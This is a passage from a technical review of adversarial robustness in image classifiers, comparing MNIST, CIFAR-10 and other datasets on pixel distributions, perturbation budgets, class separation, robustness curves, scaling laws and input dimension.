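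Chen and colleagues then chose the permitted colours to suit each dataset. With 300 colours, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 46.90%. They found no clearly separate clusters among the roughly four million distinct colours in the CIFAR-10 training images. An attacker can change the rounded value of 47 pixels in the median MNIST image, which allows 2⁴⁷ different results. The median CIFAR-10 image with 300 colours allows about 300²⁷⁶.

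### Detectors that worked only on MNIST

Other defences besides rounding also benefit from MNIST's peculiarities. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods that try to flag adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Adaptive attacks defeated all ten, but several behaved quite differently on MNIST and CIFAR-10 even before the attacker adapted to them.

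A detector by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel used principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered from most to least variation among the training images. On MNIST, adversarial examples had far more weight on the last patterns than natural images did. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in MNIST but become slightly positive under typical attacks. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank border.

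Another detector, by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, compared a network's internal features for an image with its features for training images of the predicted class. It detected adversarial examples on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, in 80% of cases, the adversarial example looked more typical of its predicted class than the original image did. A third method trained the network to assign adversarial examples to a separate class. It detected 98.5% of them on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it detected 70% while wrongly flagging 40% of natural images.

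One detector did worse on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, contrary to this pattern. It switched parts of the network off at random and looked for unstable predictions, and it caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, so MNIST is not simply an easier version of the same test.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that testing a defence on MNIST alone is not enough. The defences they studied that had been tested only on MNIST typically failed on CIFAR-10, either because they could not classify it accurately or gave little or no protection. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test for the time, but thought harder datasets such as ImageNet might become necessary. Their experiments explain the border effect, but comparing two datasets cannot separate the effect of pixel values from the effects of all the other differences between them.

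### Changing the pixels and keeping the objects

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of pixel values by altering each dataset's images while keeping the objects recognisable and the labels the same. They trained and tested a new network on each version.

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a given distribution of images. In theory, an invertible change to the images doesn't affect it, since a classifier can undo the change before classifying them. But the change can raise or lower robust error, because it may move images of different classes closer together or further apart while the attacker's budget stays fixed.

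Their example uses points spread evenly over all combinations of d values between 0 and 1. At first, the label depends on whether the first value exceeds 1/2. The best classifier makes no errors without an attack. An attacker can flip only the points whose first value is within ε of 1/2, so the robust error is 2ε, or about 6% at ε = 8/255. An invertible map then rearranges the points so that the label depends on whether the sum of all the values exceeds d/2. The best classifier still makes no errors on clean points, but:

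robust error ≥ 1 − 1/(4dε²)

For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the robust error is at least 92%. An attacker can move every value by ε in the same direction, which shifts their sum by about 96, or six times its standard deviation of 16.

Ding and colleagues also proved that if images were spread evenly over all possible pixel values, with ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate classifier would be vulnerable on at least 94% of them at an L2 budget of 0.5. Real images are not spread evenly, and binarised MNIST, in which every pixel is rounded to 0 or 1, is an extreme case. Using a training method that can prove robustness, they reached a provable robust error of 3.00% on binarised MNIST at an L∞ budget of 0.3, compared with 37.70% on ordinary MNIST. Clean accuracy on binarised MNIST was 97.65%.

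Provable robust error can be much higher than the true robust error. When Ding and colleagues instead used adversarial training and a PGD attack, robust accuracy was 98.1% on binarised MNIST and 95.1% on ordinary MNIST, a difference of 3 points. Much of the 35-point gap in provable error may therefore exist because robustness is easier to *prove* on binary images.

### Smoothing MNIST and saturating CIFAR-10

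The main experiments made MNIST less binary and CIFAR-10 more binary. To smooth an MNIST image, Ding and colleagues blurred it by averaging over small squares of pixels, then kept the brighter of the original and blurred values at each pixel. This surrounds the strokes with grey, and larger squares add more of it.

For CIFAR-10, they used a saturation formula that pushes each pixel value x towards 0 or 1:

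x′ = sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

At p = 2 the image stays the same, and as p grows it approaches full binarisation. For x = 0.7 and p = 8, 2x − 1 = 0.4 and the exponent is 2/8 = 0.25. Since 0.4^0.25 ≈ 0.795, x′ ≈ 0.795/2 + 1/2 ≈ 0.90. By symmetry, a pixel at 0.3 moves to about 0.10.

The table shows selected results. The MNIST attack used 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.3, and the CIFAR-10 attack used 10 steps at ε = 8/255.

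| Version | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarised | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 × 5 pixels | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 × 8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original (p = 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
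| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fully binarised | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Smoothing MNIST lowered robust accuracy by 12 points but barely lowered clean accuracy under ordinary training. Saturating CIFAR-10 to p = 16 raised robust accuracy by 36 points, even though ordinary classification became slightly harder. At that saturation level, PGD failed to change the network's prediction on 98.4% of images, so most of the remaining errors were mistakes the network also made without an attack. Both attacks are weaker than AutoAttack, so the scores are probably too high, but a difference of 36 points is hard to attribute to weak attacks alone.

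However, a fixed budget is relatively smaller on saturated CIFAR-10, even though people see the same objects in the images. At p = 8, the formula moves two nearly identical greys, 0.49 and 0.51, to about 0.31 and 0.69. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 could change one grey into the other before saturation but not afterwards. The experiment establishes that pixel values alone can change robust accuracy under a fixed budget, the measure that benchmarks report, but not that the network has learned more reliable features.

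### Choosing a harder MNIST

Smaller changes, such as those cameras routinely make, also affect measured robustness. Ding and colleagues applied gamma correction to CIFAR-10, raising each pixel value to a power γ to brighten or darken the image. A value of 0.25 becomes 0.44 at γ = 0.6 and 0.14 at γ = 1.4. Over this range, the clean accuracy of ordinary networks hardly changed, while both the clean and the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely. Two datasets of the same objects, photographed at different exposures, could therefore lead to different conclusions about the same training method.

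Ding and colleagues then ran an edge detector over Fashion-MNIST, leaving only outlines, and compared the result with the original. They trained on both datasets the same way they had on MNIST.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Edge-detected Fashion-MNIST | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

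Fashion-MNIST images and their outlines are both harder to classify than MNIST, and the outlines are harder because edge detection discards information. However, robust accuracy is 21 points higher on the outlines. Ordinary Fashion-MNIST behaves like CIFAR-10, with a large gap between clean and robust accuracy, while the outlines behave like binarised MNIST.

Low clean accuracy therefore doesn't show that a dataset would be a more demanding replacement for MNIST. A dataset of complicated black-and-white symbols could be very hard to classify and still let a network become robust by thresholding. Plotting a histogram of the pixel values would help detect this problem early, as would testing an ordinary network on rounded pixel values. Fashion-MNIST looks like a better choice than its outlines by both measures, although rounding still raised an ordinary network's robust accuracy from zero to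 38% in Chen and colleagues' test at ε = 0.1.

### Explanations that Ding and colleagues tested

The gain from saturation might arise because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so an attacker can move a pixel at 0 or 1 in only one direction. Full binarisation shrinks the volume of allowed changes to a CIFAR-10 image by a factor of nearly 2³⁰⁰⁰. Ding and colleagues tested this explanation by letting PGD leave the valid range. Robust accuracy fell from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully binarised CIFAR-10 and from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original images. The largest change was a drop of two points on binarised MNIST, so they rejected the explanation.

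Saturation also moves images of different classes farther apart, and robust accuracy tended to rise with this distance. But distance alone doesn't determine robustness. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of original and binarised MNIST until both had the same average distance between classes as a smoothed version. Robust accuracy was still lower on the smoothed images (91.3%) than on the original (94.6%) or binarised ones (98.6%). They measured distance in L2 although the attack was L∞, because the L∞ distance between two images is nearly always close to 1. A better measure of class separation might explain more of the variation in robustness.

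Larger networks did not remove the differences either. On the most heavily smoothed MNIST, doubling the network's width raised robust accuracy from 83.1% to 86.9%, but doubling the width again lowered accuracy to 83.8%. On original CIFAR-10, making the network four times as wide raised robust accuracy on the training images from 50.4% to 90.3% but lowered it on the test images from 45.5% to 43.2%. More training images helped on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the benefit levelled off. Ding and colleagues say they found no definitive explanation.

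### The same architecture on both datasets

Ding and colleagues used a small network for every version of MNIST and a much larger one for every version of CIFAR-10. This is fine for comparing versions of one dataset, but the gap between the two datasets could partly reflect the choice of network and budget. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, kept those choices the same for both datasets. They enlarged MNIST to 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels so that identical networks could take either dataset. For each of three architectures, they trained 20 networks per dataset from matching sets of random starting weights, and attacked all of them with the same range of ε, from 0 to 0.3.

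Since CIFAR-10 networks start with lower clean accuracy, Kunhardt and colleagues measured how well each network kept the accuracy it had. With f(ε) for accuracy under attack at budget ε:

R = [average of f(ε) for ε from 0 to 0.3] / f(0)

A network whose accuracy never fell would have R = 1. After full training, LeNet, a small convolutional network, averaged 0.52 on MNIST and 0.10 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for the other two architectures, including those from another experiment. In that experiment, each image was an equal blend of an MNIST digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph, and some networks learned to classify the digit while others learned to classify the object.

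| Architecture | MNIST | Blend, naming the digit | Blend, naming the object | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Fully connected | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

MNIST networks kept more of their accuracy with every architecture, so the choice of network can't be the whole reason for the gap. Ding and colleagues always kept the labels, so their design could not test the effect of changing the task. With the blended images, both tasks use the same kind of image, yet networks that named digits were several times more robust than networks that named objects. Pixel values therefore explain only part of the gap, and what the network has to recognise also matters.

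The drop in R from MNIST to blended digits is harder to interpret. Blending adds a distracting background, but it also halves the contrast of the digit, so the same ε is twice as large relative to the strokes. Either change could have caused the drop.

The attack is a more serious weakness. Kunhardt and colleagues used only FGSM, on networks without adversarial training. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an ordinary MNIST network scored zero under 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.3, so a value of 0.57 mostly measures how quickly accuracy falls under a weak attack. The CIFAR-10 values are also close to chance. A network with 80% clean accuracy would have an R of about 0.125 if its accuracy under attack fell to that of random guessing.

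Neither study directly measures how much of the usual gap in robust accuracy between MNIST and CIFAR-10 comes from pixel values. Ding and colleagues used adversarial training and a stronger attack, but their perturbation budget for MNIST was nearly ten times their budget for CIFAR-10. Kunhardt and colleagues used equal budgets but tested undefended networks. To measure the effect directly, researchers would need to test adversarially trained networks of one architecture on original, smoothed and saturated images, using a strong attack and the same range of budgets.

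## Choosing a perturbation size for each dataset

Kunhardt and colleagues attacked their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with the same values of ε, while most studies use ε = 0.3 on MNIST and ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Neither choice makes the two tests equally hard, because the effect of a given ε depends on the images.

### Converting L∞ budgets to L2 lengths

If an attacker moves all d values in an image by the full L∞ budget ε, the L2 length of the change is:

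√(d · ε²) = ε√d

This is the largest L2 length that the budget allows. An attacker can always reach it if ε is at most 0.5, because every value between 0 and 1 can then move by ε in at least one direction and stay in that range.

| Dataset | Values per image (d) | L∞ budget | Largest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.7 |
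| ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

On ImageNet, the attacker may change each pixel value only half as much as on CIFAR-10, but the whole perturbation can be 3.5 times as large in L2 norm because the image has 49 times as many values.

L2 length doesn't measure difficulty either. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found that the closest two images with different labels in a sample of 10,000 MNIST digits were 3.03 apart in L2, much less than the 8.4 that an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows. An attacker with that budget still can't turn one of these digits into the other, because some pixels would have to change by most of their range. It is more useful to compare the budget with the distance between classes in the same norm.

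### How far apart the classes are

Class separation is the distance between an image and the nearest image with a different label. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a dataset r-separated if images with different labels are always at least 2r apart. They proved that a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class will label every image in such a dataset correctly under any change smaller than r.

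1. An attacker moves an image x by less than r, which produces x′.
2. The distance from x′ to the correct class is therefore less than r, since x belongs to that class.
3. Every image z of another class is at least 2r from x. The route from x to z through x′ can't be shorter than the direct one, so z is more than r from x′.
4. The nearest class to x′ is still the correct one.

If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, no classifier can be robust on both. The image halfway between them is within ε of each, so any label the classifier gives it will be wrong for at least one of them.

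The table compares 2ε with the smallest L∞ distance between images with different labels. The figures for full training sets come from Yang and colleagues, and those for 10,000-image samples come from Risse and colleagues. Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Closest pair, full training set | Closest pair, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.737 | 0.88 |
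| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | 0.36 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 0.063 | 0.094 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.27 |
| German traffic signs | 4/255 | 0.031 | – | 0.07 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | – |

The distances are larger in the samples because a smaller set of images is less likely to contain a close pair. For SVHN, Yang and colleagues first removed three of the 73,257 training images because they were either duplicates with conflicting labels or extremely noisy.

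In every row, the closest pair is more than 2ε apart, but a budget from one dataset may be far too large for another. If ε were 0.1 for every dataset, 2ε would be 0.2, which is well below the minimum distance for MNIST, just below the minimum for CIFAR-10 and more than twice the minimum for SVHN. MNIST's budget of 0.3 is also too large for Fashion-MNIST, even though both have the same image format. The closest traffic signs are only 0.90 apart in L2, so CIFAR-10's standard L2 budget of 0.5 would make perfect robustness on them impossible.

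Risse and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 classifiers must trade accuracy for robustness at a perturbation size of about 0.25, where an attacker can turn one image completely into another. Under the halfway argument, the limit is half the distance between the closest pair of images, or about 0.135 in their sample. Both limits depend on the closest pair, so a slightly larger perturbation might make a classifier fail on only a few images.

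### Why separation doesn't guarantee a robust network

Separation does not determine how difficult a dataset is. CIFAR-10's closest training images are 3.4 times as far apart as 2ε, compared with 1.2 times for MNIST, but Mądry and colleagues' networks scored only 44.04% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 88.50% on MNIST.

The classifier in the proof needs the distance from an input to every possible image of each class, but a training set contains only a sample of those images. A new photograph of a cat may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a frog in the training set than to any of the cats, and a nearest-image rule would then misclassify it even without an attack. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on new images.

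They also found that adversarial training and two related methods produced the most robust networks, whose outputs changed least when the input changed slightly. But all three methods did much better on training images than on test images, as did Ding and colleagues' widest CIFAR-10 network. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for the two related methods and improved their clean and robust accuracy on test images.

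Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in the data. To reach this conclusion, they assume that an image keeps its correct label everywhere within the perturbation budget.

### Robustness curves

The choice of ε can also change which of two models looks better. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against ε. It starts at clean accuracy, where ε = 0, and never rises, because a larger ε allows every change that a smaller one does.

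Suppose an attacker needs a change of size 1.5 to fool model A on every image. Model B fails on half the images after a tiny change, but the other half require a change of size 3. At ε = 1, A scores 100% and B scores 50%. At ε = 2, A scores zero and B still scores 50%. The ranking reverses at ε = 1.5, so it depends on whether the evaluator tests above or below that value.

Risse and colleagues found crossings among published CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows their robust errors converted to robust accuracies. Margin training pushes the boundaries between classes away from the training images, and its multi-norm version does this for several norms at once.

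| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin plus adversarial | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin, multi-norm | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Among the four robust methods, adversarial training ranks first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. It leads provable-bound training by five points at 1/255 but trails it by 19 at 8/255. It also trails multi-norm margin training by one point at 8/255, but that difference means little. If the curves for adversarial and provable-bound training were straight between the first two budgets, they would cross at about 2/255. All five networks are small convolutional networks, and the attack was PGD with standard settings, so a stronger attack could move the crossing.

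The ranking of two networks that differ only in their training budget can also depend on the test budget. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and another at 16/255, and tested both with GAMA-PGD, a strong gradient attack. At a test budget of 8/255, the first scored 49.0% and the second 46.7%. At 16/255, the first scored 15.8% and the second 26.7%. Training at the larger budget lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

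Testing at two or three budgets reduces the risk of a misleading ranking but can't remove it. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, one can construct data and two classifiers where one classifier ranks higher at every budget in the first list and the other ranks higher at every budget in the second. They examined 22 robustness papers from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, and found that 12 gave results for a single budget and only five considered a wide range.

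A curve may also show that a network has overfitted to its training budget. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curves of networks trained at ε = 0.1 changed slope near 0.1. Training could have moved the class boundaries just beyond 0.1, which would improve the score at 0.1 but give little protection at 0.12. Drawing the curve takes a lot of computation, however, because the evaluator must estimate the smallest successful change for every image.

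### Changes that alter the correct label

Robust accuracy counts any change of answer as an error, even if the attack has altered the image so much that people would change their answer too. A network that keeps its original answer on such an image is scored as correct, although that label is now wrong.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) created MNIST images of this kind within L∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, some automatically and others by hand, and asked people to label them. A network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% agreed with the human labels on 63% of the automatic examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The certificate was mathematically valid, but it guaranteed only that the network would keep its original answer, which was no longer correct. Since the handmade images were designed to change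 people's answers, the 12% doesn't show how often an ordinary attack would do so.

This is consistent with the separation measurements. Any two MNIST training images with different labels are at least 0.737 apart, but the dataset doesn't contain every ambiguous shape between a 3 and an 8, so people may start to see an 8 long before the image matches any 8 in the dataset.

The budget at which labels change also varies from image to image, partly because images differ in contrast. Suppose a house number is 20/255 brighter than its background. An attacker can darken the digit and brighten the background, each by the full budget. A budget of 4/255 can therefore reduce the difference to 12/255, and a budget of 8/255 can reduce it to 4/255. At 10/255, the digit can disappear.

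Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast images in SVHN and CIFAR-10 changed their apparent label at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. They treat 4/255 as the limit for imperceptible changes on SVHN, compared with 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their evidence is example images rather than a survey of viewers, so 4/255 is a reasonable working value but not a measured threshold. They also tested SVHN at 12/255, where 2ε is almost exactly the distance of 0.094 between its closest training images.

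The perturbation size greatly affects robust accuracy. In one study, the best SVHN network had a robust accuracy of 77.96% at 4/255 and 33.63% at 12/255, both under AutoAttack.

### Training and testing at larger budgets

According to Addepalli and colleagues, some CIFAR-10 images attacked within a perturbation limit of 16/255 look unchanged, while others partly resemble another class. Ordinary adversarial training uses the original label for all of them. The network must therefore still classify a frog that has started to look like a deer as a frog, which conflicts with what it learns from real deer.

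Because of this conflict, training with a larger perturbation budget can reduce robustness, even against perturbations of that larger size. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, had 19.3% robust accuracy at 16/255 after training at 8/255, but only 10.1% after training at 16/255. Its clean accuracy also fell, from 80.5% to 75.3%.

Addepalli and colleagues therefore alternated between two kinds of training example at large perturbation budgets. One kind stays visually close to the original image, and the network is trained to keep its prediction the same. The other comes from a stronger attack that may change what the image shows, so the training target combines the network's predictions for the original and attacked images. With a ResNet-18, this method reached 50.88% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22.05% at 16/255. The best earlier methods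 in their comparison reached 49.87% and 19.53%.

For their main results at 16/255, they used two gradient-free attacks, Square Attack and RayS, because gradient attacks on robust networks tend to produce images that resemble another class. The same ResNet-18 scored 29.56% under these two attacks. Some of the 7.5-point difference from AutoAttack may come from excluding images whose correct label had changed. But gradient-free attacks are also usually weaker on CIFAR-10, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

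### Scaling laws for robustness on CIFAR-10

Even the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 may be large enough to change the correct label of some images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why robust accuracy at this budget was only 71% when clean accuracy was close to 100%. They first studied whether larger networks and more data would close the gap.

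They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical comparison of generated and real images in which zero is a perfect match. The FIDs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and training data. For N parameters and D training images of perfect quality, their main fit was:

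loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but the 0.48 remains. Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their trained networks:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The predicted accuracy limit for infinitely large networks with unlimited perfect data is about 90%, at a loss of 0.48. With one of the best actual generators tested, the remaining loss is 0.56 and the limit is about 84%.

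The laws also imply that network size and the number of training images should grow at roughly the same rate if the synthetic images are good. The previous record-holder, which scored 70.69%, was too large for its amount of data. With the same compute, a network less than a third of its size scored 71.59%. The largest network, with 366 million parameters, has the highest confirmed score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 73.71%. It trained on 500 million samples drawn from its 300 million synthetic images, with some original CIFAR-10 images mixed in.

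These results support the formula as a guide to training, but the 90% limit is a long extrapolation from networks that scored at most about 74%. A second formula, which allows for overfitting to imperfect synthetic images, leaves a loss of 0.52, and the same conversion gives a limit of about 87%. The laws also cover only WideResNets, so they may not apply to the transformers that have since achieved higher reported scores.

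Scaling alone looks impractical even if the limit is correct. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. That is hundreds of millions of times the compute they used for the 73.71% network.

### Attacked images that people also misclassified

AutoAttack fooled the 73.71% network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the attacked versions to three members of their team and to GPT-4. Each chose one of the ten classes for each image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the original versions.

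On average, people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and it fell by at least 21% for every person. They labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 44% for GPT-4. If people had correctly labelled all 7,371 images on which the network withstood the attack, their average accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%.

That figure is close to the limit from the main scaling law. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that both arise because some attacked images no longer show the labelled object, so neither people nor networks can reliably classify them. The match is suggestive, but the human figure depends on three raters and an untested assumption about 7,371 images, and the scaling limit depends on the chosen formula.

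Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of these, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues describe these images as clear depictions of the wrong class. The others were too ambiguous to recognise.

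| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated human average | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Without the invalid images, the network is still 17 points below the human estimate, so these images explain only part of its errors. The validity rule used only the answers for the attacked versions, so some of the 727 may also have been hard to recognise before the attack.

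The 79.49% is not directly comparable with other networks' scores. AutoAttack produces different images for each network, and this list includes only images that fooled this network. Excluding them removes 727 of the network's errors and none of its correct answers. A fair revised benchmark would need the same kind of human check for every network.

Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that three raters are too few, and they put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could test the result. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) provides a little supporting evidence from CIFAR-100. It describes attacks at 8/255 that turned a house into a road and the sea into a mountain, and reports that people at a lecture agreed with the new labels. But the audience chose from a limited set of classes, and the note was written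 to defend a method that earlier attacks had apparently broken.

A change can also be visible without altering the label. Addepalli and colleagues describe 8/255 as imperceptible on CIFAR-10, but *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed survey participants an 8/255 image as an example of a highly perturbed image.

### Why benchmarks still use norm budgets

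Critics point out that norm budgets fit human perception badly. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8/255 can change what some images show, while many perturbations of 16/255 leave the object recognisable. Real attackers have no reason to stay within either limit. The usual values of ε are also conventions, and Risse and colleagues found no published reasons for them.

Replacing norms with a measure of what people see is very hard. Tramèr and colleagues showed that finding a perfect perceptual distance is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier. Such a distance would always place an image closer to images with the same true label than to images with a different one, so anyone who had it could classify a new image by comparing it with one labelled example of each class and choosing the nearest.

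An imperfect distance measure can still be useful, but it may have the same weaknesses as the networks under test. Addepalli and colleagues tried LPIPS, which compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. The standard version, which uses an ordinary network, failed to distinguish changes that altered the label from changes that did not. LPIPS worked only when they used an adversarially trained network instead.

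Some researchers drop the limit and study unrestricted attacks, which may change an image in any way that people are likely to overlook. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for evaluating such attacks, notes that without a norm the changes are not guaranteed to be imperceptible, so people have to check the images. These checks require a large, unbiased group of participants. Bartoldson and colleagues needed 5,258 labels from each of their three raters to assess a single network.

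Anyone can check in a fraction of a second whether an image is within 8/255 of the original, and everyone will get the same answer. Robustness to small norm-bounded changes is also a sensible minimum requirement, since a network that fails on them is unlikely to be safe against an attacker with more freedom. Evaluators can keep these advantages and avoid the worst problems by choosing ε separately for each dataset, plotting accuracy over a range of budgets and asking people to label a sample of the attacked images.

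## Image size, training data and faulty labels

Networks are much easier to fool on ImageNet than on MNIST, whose images are far smaller. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) note in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* that this has led some researchers to suspect that larger images are inherently harder to defend. If they are right, tests on small images overstate how well defences would work on larger ones. But ImageNet differs from MNIST in content as well as image size, so comparing the two can't show whether size is the cause.

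### Enlarging MNIST without adding detail

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images without changing their content by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. With b = 2, the image grows from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels.

Enlarging a perturbation δ in the same way makes b² copies of each of its values, so its L2 length becomes:

√(b² · Σ δᵢ²) = b · ‖δ‖₂

A perturbation of length 1.5 therefore has length 3 when the image is enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels and 6 at 112 × 112, although it looks the same. Shafahi and colleagues proved that the limits on robustness scale in the same way. If every possible MNIST classifier is vulnerable to changes of length ε on at least a share p of a class, then every possible classifier of images enlarged by a factor of b per side is vulnerable to changes of length bε on at least the same share. The reverse also holds. Both directions can be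 shown by turning each kind of classifier into the other.

1. Take any classifier for large images. It also works on small ones if the user enlarges them first. An attack of length ε that fools this combination becomes, once enlarged, an attack of length bε on the large-image classifier.
2. Take any classifier for small images. It also works on large ones if the user first averages each b × b block into one pixel. Averaging divides the L2 length of a change by at least b, so an attack of length bε on the large image becomes an attack of length ε or less on the small one.

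The same reasoning covers L∞ budgets, except that ε stays the same, because neither copying nor averaging makes the largest pixel change any bigger.

The theorem concerns the best possible classifier, and trained networks can do much worse. Without adversarial training, Shafahi and colleagues' networks were far easier to fool on enlarged MNIST than on the original. With adversarial training, each doubling of the image width doubled the perturbation needed to fool the networks, as predicted. The extra vulnerability of the ordinary networks therefore came from the training method.

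Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 MNIST, which has 3,136 values per image, with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Both have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Image size can't explain that gap. The researchers attribute it to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10 images, but they didn't measure complexity directly. The datasets also differ in pixel values and in what the network has to recognise.

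### Why theory predicts more vulnerability in large images

Shafahi and colleagues' general theorem seems at first to contradict their result for enlarged MNIST. It covers images spread over the cube of all possible pixel values from 0 to 1. For a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, the share of images that it misclassifies, or that an attacker can make it misclassify with an L2 change of length ε, is at least:

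1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives the exponent used here, correcting a misprint in the original theorem. U measures how tightly the class is packed. It equals 1 if the images are spread evenly over the cube and grows as they are concentrated in a smaller part of it.

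The share is over 99% when U = 1 and ε = 1, however many pixels the image has. The largest L2 distance between two images grows with the square root of the number of pixels. It is 28 for MNIST and 1,000 for a grey image of a million pixels. A change of length 1 is therefore much smaller relative to that distance in the larger image, but it would still fool the classifier almost every time.

Neighbouring pixels in real images tend to have similar values, and in enlarged MNIST images many neighbouring pixels are identical. Enlarging the images raises U by exactly enough to cancel the effect of the extra pixels, so the two results are consistent.

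Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, looked for the cause in the networks instead of the images. Their argument starts with a single artificial neuron that adds up d pixel values, each multiplied by a weight. Before training, programmers usually set the weights at random, with a typical size of 1/√d, so that the output stays at a similar scale for any d. An L∞ attacker changes every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the output. The d contributions all add up:

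d · ε · (1/√d) = ε√d

Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, and its effect would not grow with d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d rule also holds for untrained deep networks of many common designs, although their theorems don't cover networks with shortcut connections, such as ResNets.

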